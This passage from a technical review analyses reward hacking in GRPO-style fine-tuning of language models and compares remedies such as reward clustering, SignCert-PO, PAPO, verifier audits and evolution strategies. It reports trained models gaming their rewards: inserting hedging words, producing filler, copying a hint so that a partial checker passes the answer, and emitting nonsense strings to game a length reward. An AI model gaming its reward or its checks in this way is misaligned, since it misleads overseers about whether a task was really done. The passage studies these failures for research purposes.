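The experiments trained Qwen3 models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. A model earned 10 points for success and none for failure. At each step, it also predicted what it would observe next, and a fixed rule scored the prediction. The extra reward was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the extra reward could total at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

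GRPO compared four attempts at each task. When all four failed, the main reward was the same for all of them and the remaining differences came mostly from the predictions. If $s_i$ is an attempt's prediction score before multiplication by $\lambda$, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of these scores, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

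Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the coefficient $\lambda$ on the prediction reward. A smaller $\lambda$ has an effect only once the prediction reward varies less than something else in the group, such as a penalty for invalid actions, or less than the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with a 4-billion-parameter model. In all three runs, advantages in groups of failed attempts reached between 7 and 9, which is possible because the program pools all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values. All three runs ended with a success rate of 0 or 1 percent. The models learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became almost perfect and they stopped completing tasks. This produced more groups in which every attempt failed, where the prediction reward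 mattered most.

Further runs removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Division, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Division and prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% |
| Neither | 52.6% |
| Division and prediction reward, skipping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Division and a random reward that varies as much as the prediction reward | 23.4% |

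These rates have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the runs that used the prediction reward without the division were not measurably better or worse than ordinary training.

Fresh noise affects training differently from an error that a policy can learn. Enlarging the random reward cut the success rate by more than half, because the noise obscured the useful signal. But the model had no way to increase a random reward and, unlike with the prediction reward, it never settled into a behaviour with no successes.

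In one run, Wang removed the division 70 steps after the collapse, which was too late to help. The advantages shrank to about 0.1 as expected, but by then the model had no successful attempts to learn from, and it still failed every task in the next 11 evaluations.

The gaps in the prediction reward, which is not a learned reward model, reflect real differences in how well the model predicted. They are spurious only as a guide to completing the task. But the cancellation applies to any small difference in score, so scaling down a reward model's scores does not weaken its spurious distinctions as long as the division remains.

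### The case for enlarging small gaps

A small gap can also reflect a real difference, and a method that uses the gap without rescaling it will then learn slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this can happen even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

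They tested the result on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a high-quality reward model standing in for true quality. One of the rewards they trained against ranked responses exactly as true quality did, but with much smaller gaps. True quality improved considerably more slowly with this reward than with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly but separated them more widely. Across all the rewards they tried, the improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

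These runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo the disadvantage of small gaps, at least if all of a group's gaps had shrunk in the same proportion. The result therefore supports dividing when small gaps are accurate.

But high variance only makes the policy learn faster to produce whatever the reward model prefers. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models. For every initial policy, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but true quality did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate.

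The most direct defence of the division comes from Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They studied right-or-wrong rewards and proved that the expected reward for a question curves less, as a function of the policy's parameters, when the answers vary less. A flatter function allows a larger step without overshooting, and dividing by a small standard deviation produces one. Their bound on training time changes by a factor of

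$$2.5\times\text{average standard deviation of the rewards}$$

compared with training without the division. If the policy gets every question right 10 percent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the factor is 0.75, which is an improvement. If it gets every question right half the time, the factor is 1.25 and the bound is worse. The proof assumes that each question has only one correct response and that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another.

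In experiments on school and competition mathematics, dividing by each group's standard deviation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards differed most between questions. It made no measurable difference to a 7-billion-parameter model. Bay and Yearick saw a similar benefit in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, where GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

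With an exact grader, a low standard deviation in a group's rewards indicates that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. One success among seven failures is rare and informative, so a large step is reasonable. With a learned reward model, a low standard deviation may only mean that the responses are equally good, in which case there is nothing to learn from them.

### What remains without the division

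Without the division, the group with scores from 0.800 to 0.806 has advantages of ±0.003 and ±0.001, and the group with scores from 0.2 to 0.8 has advantages of ±0.3 and ±0.1. Bay and Yearick point out that subtracting only the group's mean gives the same advantages as an existing method, RLOO, apart from a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

If all the advantages become too small, a developer can raise the learning rate or divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. After subtracting each group's mean, that standard deviation is about 0.16 for a batch of just these two groups. The advantages are then up to 1.9 in the group with wide gaps and 0.019 in the other, so the hundredfold difference remains. But dividing this way doesn't give extra weight to hard questions with few successes, which is the benefit that Ge and colleagues found.

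Removing the division also leaves large spurious gaps unchanged and gives more influence to the prompts with the widest spread of scores. If a reward model gives very different scores to six correct answers to the same question, as Skywork V1 did for the Wimbledon winners, that prompt will have more influence than a prompt where the model makes small but accurate distinctions.

Small gaps can still add up if they always favour the same feature. Suppose the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, and the four answers with scores from 0.800 to 0.806 are equally good but increasingly long. Without the division, the longest answer's advantage is 0.003 instead of 1.34. An advantage of 0.003 hardly matters on a single prompt, but suppose the longest answer gets it on every prompt, while differences in quality, unrelated to length, change its advantage by about 0.2 in either direction.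 After $n$ prompts, the length bias adds up to $0.003n$ and the quality differences to about $0.2\sqrt{n}$. The length bias becomes larger after about 4,400 prompts, or 70 updates with 64 prompts each.

A KL penalty can stop this drift while the gap is small. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy under such a penalty implies that a reward gap of 0.006 between the longest and shortest answers makes the longest only about 13 percent more common relative to the shortest. The penalty offers much less protection with the division, because dividing this group's scores by 0.0022 has the same effect at the start of training as reducing $\beta$ to about 1/450 of its value. Developers who train with right-or-wrong rewards often omit the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did, because an exact grader stays reliable as the policy changes. A reward model becomes less reliable, so omitting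 the penalty when training with one would let even a slight preference for length continue to build up.

Wang and colleagues make the related point that shrinking or clipping the advantages slows the policy down but doesn't stop it from pursuing the reward model's errors. Reward hacking also occurs in methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation. In Razin and colleagues' RLOO runs, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under the true reward, and they warn that it can fall if training continues long enough. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores fell even under best-of-N selection, which doesn't calculate advantages.

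## Rewards that allow ties, 2026

Group normalization can't enlarge a gap of zero, so one remedy is to give equally good responses exactly the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces such ties from existing reward models by replacing the scores in each group with a few whole numbers, so that responses with similar scores get the same reward.

They also answer the argument that a policy learns faster from a reward model whose scores vary more. In their view, this variance helps the policy when the responses differ in quality but harms it when they are equally good.

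### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the responses to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, and that people have no reason to prefer one member of a class to another. Let $u$ be a response's class and $r$ its score, and let any score gap up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ count as a tie. Two probabilities then describe a reward model:

$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r_a>r_b+\epsilon\mid u_a>u_b\big)\qquad\qquad S(\epsilon)=P\big(|r_a-r_b|\le\epsilon\mid u_a=u_b\big)$$

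$D$ is discriminative ability, the chance that a truly better response outscores a worse one by more than the tolerance. $S$ is specificity, the chance that two equally good responses tie. Oversensitivity is $1-S$.

Ordinary accuracy is the average of the two at zero tolerance, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. Most benchmark pairs contain one better and one worse response, so benchmarks mainly measure discriminative ability. The best reward models reach 94 percent on RewardBench and 84 percent on its successor, RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with several right answers, in a category called Ties, but that category contributes only a sixteenth of the average score.

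### Why no single tolerance is enough

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be as oversensitive as possible. Suppose neighbouring classes are one point apart, and each response's score has a fixed error drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The classes never overlap, so discriminative ability at zero tolerance is 100 percent. Specificity is zero, because two responses in the same class almost never have the same error and so almost never get the same score.

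Raising the tolerance improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. The difference between two errors lies between −1 and 1 and has a triangular distribution that peaks at zero.

- A response from the next class up leads by 1 plus this difference. Its lead is $\epsilon$ or less when the difference is below $\epsilon-1$, and the corner of the triangle beyond that point has an area of $\epsilon^2/2$.
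- Two equally good responses fail to tie when the difference is above $\epsilon$ or below $-\epsilon$. Each of these corners has an area of $(1-\epsilon)^2/2$.

Therefore

$$D(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\qquad\qquad S(\epsilon)=1-(1-\epsilon)^2=\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

Their average is $\tfrac12+\epsilon-\tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which is highest at a tolerance of $\epsilon=\tfrac23$. Discriminative ability is then 7/9 and specificity 8/9, so the average is 5/6. But if there are only two classes, a cutoff halfway between them can give every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, which makes both quantities 100 percent.

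The cutoff does better in this comparison because it uses information about where the classes lie, whereas a tolerance uses only the gap between two scores. A badly placed cutoff does much worse. One that runs through the middle of a class separates half of all pairs in that class. An algorithm still has to find good boundaries, because the theorem proves only that they exist.

With bell-shaped errors, the classes overlap and the cutoff's advantage shrinks. When two classes are two standard deviations of error apart, the halfway cutoff averages 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the original scores at their best tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that the cutoff does better however large the errors are, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the distance between the classes.

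In this example, the cutoff's discriminative ability is 71 percent, well below the original scores' 92 percent at zero tolerance. But most of the lost comparisons become ties, and the chance that the worse response scores higher falls from 8 percent to 2.5 percent.

### From scores to clusters

The practical method, reward clustering, needs no new training of the reward model. For each group of responses to a prompt, it works as follows:

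1. It scores every response four times with Monte Carlo dropout, switching off a random 2 percent of the network's units each time. The spread of these scores gives an uncertainty $\sigma_i$ for response $i$.
2. For each pair of responses, it calculates the probability that their scores are really within $\Delta$ points of each other. If $g$ is the gap between the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, this is
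$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-g}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-g}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$
3. It merges the most similar responses into clusters, and keeps merging as long as every pair within a cluster has a probability above a limit $p^*$.
4. It ranks the clusters by their mean score and gives each response the rank of its cluster as a reward.

The settings for Skywork V1 were $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$. Suppose five responses score −1, −4, −6, −12 and −15, each with an uncertainty of 3. The probability that two responses' true scores differ by less than $\Delta$ is 88 percent if their measured scores are five points apart, 83 percent if they are six apart and 76 percent if they are seven apart. The first three responses form one cluster and the last two another, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

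The responses at −6 and −12 are close enough to tie if compared on their own, but they end up in different clusters because −1 and −12 are too far apart to share one. Rudolph's partial order could leave such a chain of near-ties intact, whereas clustering has to split it somewhere.

A larger $\sigma$ makes a tie less likely, because it lowers the probability that two scores are within $\Delta$ of each other. If the uncertainty were 6 points instead of 3, that probability would be only 76 percent even for two responses with identical scores, and they would go into separate clusters. Unlike threshold selection, which requires evidence that a new candidate is better, reward clustering requires evidence that responses are equal before merging them. On unfamiliar text, where dropout scores may vary more, the method could therefore preserve the least reliable distinctions.

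The uncertainty estimate seems to matter little. When Viswanathan and colleagues varied the number of dropout passes for Skywork V1 from 3 to 12, specificity stayed between 43.3 and 43.6 percent. This suggests that the results depend mainly on $\Delta$ and $p^*$. The team chose both values separately for each reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts with labelled groups of equally good answers. The extra passes made GRPO training take about 15 percent longer.

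### Prompts with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the method on the Ties prompts of RewardBench 2. They treated all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance to a tenth of their spread, which gave the original scores their best result in most settings. All figures in the table are percentages.

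| | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ability, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.0 | 93.3 |
| Discriminative ability, clustered | 97.4 | 96.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Specificity, original | 42.4 | 45.2 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Specificity, average of four dropout passes | 42.2 | 44.2 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
| Specificity, clustered | 52.5 | 50.4 | 78.5 | 56.0 |
| Benchmark's own score, original | 80.2 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
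| Benchmark's own score, clustered | 69.8 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 43.7 |

Clustering raised specificity for all four reward models and also raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability. The gains for the two Skywork models were modest because about half of the equally good pairs still counted as different.

The benchmark's own score fell for every model. It depends mostly on the share of prompts where all right answers outscore all wrong ones, and a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the prompt. For Skywork V1, this share dropped from 99.0 to 74.5 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues rightly object that a model can be quite oversensitive and still score well on the benchmark, but clustering also removed a correct distinction on about a quarter of the prompts.

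Averaging the dropout scores made specificity slightly worse for three models and much worse for GRM. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) offers an explanation. The average over all random dropout patterns is another fixed reward function, which a policy can still exploit. Some image generators collapsed even with dropout rates above 95 percent. Clustering uses the same random passes, but only to decide which responses should tie.

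Cutting each group's scores at the median, a crude way of creating ties, also didn't work well. It raised specificity to about 60 percent but lowered discriminative ability to about 67 percent.

### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether ties protect a policy from a known bias by building reward models biased toward hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They sampled responses to prompts with precise, checkable instructions. Most of the training pairs matched a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest matched a hedged response with an equally correct confident one, with the hedged response labeled the winner. These hedging pairs made up 10 percent of the data for one reward model and 20 percent for another.

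With 20 percent hedging pairs and the original scores, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging words. For example, it answered a riddle with "a casino", and later in training it inserted "possibly" into sentence after sentence. With clustered scores, the answer stopped changing after step 64 and the policy kept most of its skill at the main task. The original scores did less damage with 10 percent hedging pairs. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10 percent but was disastrous with 20 percent.

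Hedging still increased somewhat with clustered scores, which can happen when some scores fall near a cluster boundary. Suppose the boundaries are fixed and 10 points apart, and hedging adds 1 point to a score. If all the scores are well away from a boundary, the extra point has no effect. If they are spread evenly, it lifts one response in ten into the next cluster, for an average gain of a tenth of a rank. A 10-point difference in quality is worth one rank, so relative to quality, hedging is worth as much as it was before clustering. Ties remove a small consistent bias only if real differences in quality leave gaps between the clusters.

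### Training with four public reward models

In the most realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and tasks with precise instructions, and half were real user requests. All rewards came from a reward model, even when a program could have checked the answer. They ran each of the four reward models three times with a weak KL penalty and three times with a strong one. They tested the resulting policies on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on IFEval, which measures instruction following.

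This gave 24 comparisons between original and clustered scores. Clustered scores did clearly better in 10, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. A difference counted as clear if the ranges within one standard deviation of each average did not overlap. With three runs on each side, chance would produce such a win about one time in 20, so ten wins are far more than chance would explain. However, the three benchmarks aren't independent, because they tested the same policies.

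Viswanathan and colleagues also report that clustering never made a result significantly worse. The MATH results, in percent, give reason to doubt that this makes it a safe replacement:

| Reward model | KL penalty $\beta$ | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
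| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points. One of the three runs failed because its policy answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the actual question. The average of 33.4 and standard deviation of 28.3 are consistent with two runs near 50 percent and one near 1 percent. The failed run widened the margin so much that the drop did not count as significant. By this criterion, a collapse in one run out of three can hardly ever count as a regression.

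The original scores led to similar failures, especially with ArmoRM, so clustering may well make collapse rarer overall, but three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.2 percent on MATH before this training. Four of the eight results with clustered scores are below that, as are three of the eight with original scores. A stronger KL penalty sometimes helped more than clustering did. For GRM, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the result with original scores by 9 points, whereas clustering at the weaker penalty improved it by 6.4. For ArmoRM, clustering helped more, and the stronger penalty alone barely helped.

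All these runs used one base model and one training algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and also note that their theory covers only two quality classes, with equally large errors in each.

### What normalization does to the ranks

Clustering makes spurious updates rarer, but those that remain are as strong as real ones because GRPO standardizes cluster ranks just as it standardizes ordinary scores. If the algorithm wrongly puts one of eight equally good responses in a higher cluster than the other seven, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, exactly as if it were the only correct answer.

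The boundary can even enlarge a gap. In the example with five responses, the advantages of the scores −6 and −12 differ by 1.16 under ordinary GRPO and by 2.04 after clustering, although the two scores were close enough to tie on their own. Ranks also discard distance, so neighbouring clusters differ by one rank whether their average scores are 10 points apart or 50.

Without the division by the standard deviation, the wrongly promoted response would get an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. A group with four well-separated clusters would also count for more than a group with two. Viswanathan and colleagues used only standard GRPO, so their experiments don't show how clustering would compare with dropping the division, or how well the two would work together.

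### Learning the tie zone from graded labels

Reward clustering adds ties after the reward model is finished. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, build them into its training, using annotators who say how much better one response is. Their data have seven grades, from significantly worse through about equal to significantly better. The model learns a threshold between each pair of neighbouring grades. If $s$ is the score gap between two responses and the tie zone runs from $-\zeta$ to $\zeta$, the probability of the grade "about equal" is

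$$P(\text{about equal})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta-s)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{\zeta+s}}$$

With $\zeta=1$, the probability of a tie is 46 percent when the scores are equal and 22 percent when they are two points apart. With only three grades, the formula would be the one Rao and Kupper published in 1967.

A Llama model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for one trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. When it scored the worse response higher, the average gap was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. The training penalizes large thresholds, so part of the reduction in the gap may only reflect a smaller scale of scores, a difference that GRPO would cancel.

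Afsharrad and colleagues also tried fitting thresholds to finished reward models, which is closer to what reward clustering does. The best of these models predicted the annotators' exact grade 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the model that learned scores and thresholds together. Good thresholds therefore seem hard to add after training, at least for predicting exact grades.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe ordinal reward models as structurally identical to discretized ones, but the two differ in use. An ordinal model's learned thresholds apply to the gap between two responses' scores, and each response still has a continuous score. If a developer passes those scores to GRPO, the ties disappear. To keep the ties, the training program would have to compare responses in pairs and use the predicted grades. Afsharrad and colleagues' main experiments evaluate reward models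 and train no policies, so the effect on a policy is unknown. The method also needs graded labels, which many preference datasets lack.

### Trusting an advantage only if its sign is robust

The sign of a response's advantage determines whether an update makes that response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the continuous scores but give less weight to advantages whose sign could easily flip. They call this method SignCert-PO and describe it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

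A typical reward model turns a response into a list of features $h$ and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. With weights $w$ and group average $\bar h$, the advantage without the division is $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change this by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

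$$R_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/R_j$. A response with a large $R_j$ keeps nearly all of its advantage. The training program resets $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, 40 percent in one experiment, have an $R_j$ below $\epsilon$.

Those responses get a negative weight, so the update goes against the reward model's scores. Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$ and a response has an advantage of 0.01, but its features are at a distance of 10 from the group's average. Its adjusted advantage is −0.99, so the update strongly discourages a slightly better response instead of treating it as tied.

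Ono and colleagues tested the method with larger reward models or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against human-written reference answers. Dr. GRPO, the version without the division, is the baseline.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
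| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Assistant, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Assistant, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO took no measurable extra time. It helped most where ordinary training went badly, and made no real difference to the summaries of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On those summaries, an older method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3 percent. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings with the highest gold win rate, which a developer without a gold judge couldn't do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When $\beta$ was a tenth of its usual value, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

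The method does little to correct strong biases. $R_j$ depends on whether a response differs from the group in the direction that the weights reward, regardless of the size of the difference. If the reward model has learned to strongly favor long answers, a response that stands out mainly by its length has a large $R_j$ and keeps most of its undeserved advantage.

### When most groups tie

The drawback of ties is that the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PAPO*, using pass/fail rewards on mathematics problems. As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved, more groups had all eight answers correct, and the share of answers with an advantage of zero rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 percent and then fell to 43.0.

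Some of these ties were between answers of unequal quality, because a lucky guess and a careful proof receive the same reward if both end in the right answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had a language model grade the reasoning of correct answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their method, PAPO, standardizes these grades among the correct answers only and adds the result to the ordinary advantage. With PAPO, the share of answers with zero advantage stayed at about 44 percent, and accuracy reached 51.3 percent.

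They also tried breaking the ties with meaningless signals. Replacing the grades with random levels made the policy do worse than plain GRPO and deteriorate late in training. When they used length to separate the correct answers, accuracy briefly reached 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent. These runs are unusually direct evidence that spurious distinctions among correct answers do harm, whether they are random or reflect a consistent preference.

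Useful grades still contain some errors, and standardizing enlarges them. The grading model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 94.6 percent of correct answers. If its errors were independent, about 36 percent of groups with eight equally well-reasoned answers would contain at least one wrong grade. PAPO still improved results, so the real differences in reasoning must have outweighed the mistakes.

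Having only a few reward levels did not prevent hacking. When Tan and colleagues used the three-level grade as the whole reward, answers kept getting longer after step 300. Soon after step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward approached its maximum. The late answers were filler unrelated to the question.

### Pass/fail rewards can be hacked too

A pass/fail check gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, so any wrong answers it accepts tie with the correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this with a small Qwen model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. Their check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

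Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on examples of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4 percent of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The task was designed to make cheating easy, so these figures don't indicate how often cheating happens in ordinary training.

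GRPO gave correct and copied answers the same advantage, but the copied ones still became dominant. All answers share the same weights, so an update that favours accepted answers over rejected ones can raise the probability of copied answers more than that of correct ones. As copied answers become more common, they also contribute more to each update, which can speed up their spread.

Moya and colleagues proved that a training record of prompts, answers and verdicts can't reveal that some accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct. More verdicts from the same check don't help, and no method that relies on them alone can guarantee to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. Clusters that mix good and bad responses have a similar weakness, because the ranks no longer distinguish between them, even if the original scores did.

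Moya and colleagues addressed this by adding outside information. They audited a random sample of accepted answers for true correctness and corrected the updates accordingly. 97.2 percent of the policy's answers to new prompts were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 percent were correct when they audited only a quarter.

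## Averaging over perturbed models: evolution strategies and merged weights, 2017 to 2026

The remedies in the previous section change how a policy learns from scores. The methods in this section instead average over many slightly different models. The hope is that exploiting a quirk of the reward requires a very particular set of weights, so small changes to the weights would spoil the exploit but leave a real skill intact.

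### How an evolution strategy trains a network

An evolution strategy treats all the weights of a neural network as one long list of numbers, $\theta$. In each round, the training program makes $N$ copies of the network, adds a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on a batch of tasks. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below:

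$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Copy $i$ has weights $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and $\sigma$ sets how far the copies lie from the original. $Z_i$ is the copy's score minus the population's mean score, divided by the population's standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method averages over a population, as older evolutionary algorithms do, but the candidates are whole networks.

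Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced evolution strategies to deep learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained networks on Atari games and control tasks with results comparable to reinforcement learning, but used populations of 10,000 or more.

### Narrow and wide peaks

If raising a certain weight tends to improve the score, the copies in which the noise raised it will mostly score above average, and the update will raise it too. Over many rounds, the method climbs

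$$J(\theta)=E\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

This is the average reward $R$ of the copies around $\theta$, and it can differ a lot from the reward of $\theta$ itself.

Suppose a model has a single weight, $x$, and its reward has two bell-shaped peaks. A good solution at $x=0$ has a peak of height 1 and standard deviation 2, and an exploit at $x=10$ has a peak of height 3 and standard deviation 0.1. Averaging the reward over copies of the model, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to $x$, multiplies the height of a peak with standard deviation $w$ by $w/\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$.

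| Noise, $\sigma$ | Height of the exploit's peak | Height of the good solution's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.29, the good solution has the higher peak.

But averaging also widens the exploit's peak, so it affects the search from farther away. At $x=9$, the exploit has practically no effect on the slope of the original reward, so an optimizer following that slope moves towards the good solution. With $\sigma=0.5$, a few copies land on the exploit and score very well. The evolution strategy then moves towards the exploit and stays there, because $J$ still has a local peak there. Averaging therefore protects a search only if the search starts far enough from the exploit.

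In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies tend to find wide peaks, using a network with nearly 167,000 weights. Networks trained with an evolution strategy withstood random changes to their weights better than networks trained by estimating the slope at a single point.

### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used random changes to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 copies of the model per round, although researchers had long assumed that searching over billions of weights this way would be hopelessly inefficient.

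The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target number. The evolution strategy beat every reinforcement learning baseline on all seven models. It raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best baseline reached 43.8 percent. But the baselines varied a lot. On the smallest model, one implementation of GRPO reached at most 0.5 percent and another reached 13.0 percent, close to the evolution strategy's 14.4 percent.

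Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They base this on a different experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was a fixed formula that penalized any difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", but didn't check whether the answer was right. They trained on two prompts and tested on eight.

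The researchers ran each setting four times. With a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but the evolution strategy produced none and needed no penalty. The averages in the table exclude the runs that hacked the reward.

| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta=0$ | 0.867 | 0.86 | yes |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.871 | 1.35 | yes |
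| GRPO, $\beta=0.0167$ | 0.911 | 1.59 | no |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.0464$ | 0.881 | 1.38 | no |
| Evolution strategy, $\sigma=0.001$ | 0.889 | 0.27 | no |
| Evolution strategy, $\sigma=0.0015$ | 0.919 | 0.81 | no |

A reward of 1 means a perfect length, and 0 means 2,000 characters too many or too few. Even the best average reward, 0.919, corresponds to an error of about 160 characters. A single nonsense symbol in place of "Red" would score 0.999, but the evolution strategy didn't use this exploit. It may avoid such exploits, or it may just not have found this one yet. The table omits the hacked runs, so it can't show whether the evolution strategy ever reached rewards as high as theirs.

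Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning chooses each word at random, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol, whereas each perturbed copy always writes its most probable answer. They also argue that a hacked solution usually has few other high-scoring solutions around it, so the average score near it is low.

The first reason applies mainly to exploits that the policy has to discover. It applies less to a reward model's preference for long answers, which the policy doesn't have to discover because answers always differ in length.

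### Whether exploits are narrow

The second reason depends on the assumption that reward hacks occupy narrower peaks than honest solutions do. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for their explanation that noise smooths out a jagged reward. The assumption may well be false for the biases common in reward models. Many different sets of weights make a model long-winded, so a small change is unlikely to fix that. Solving a puzzle, however, takes a series of correct steps, and one error can ruin the answer, so the honest solution may occupy the narrower peak.

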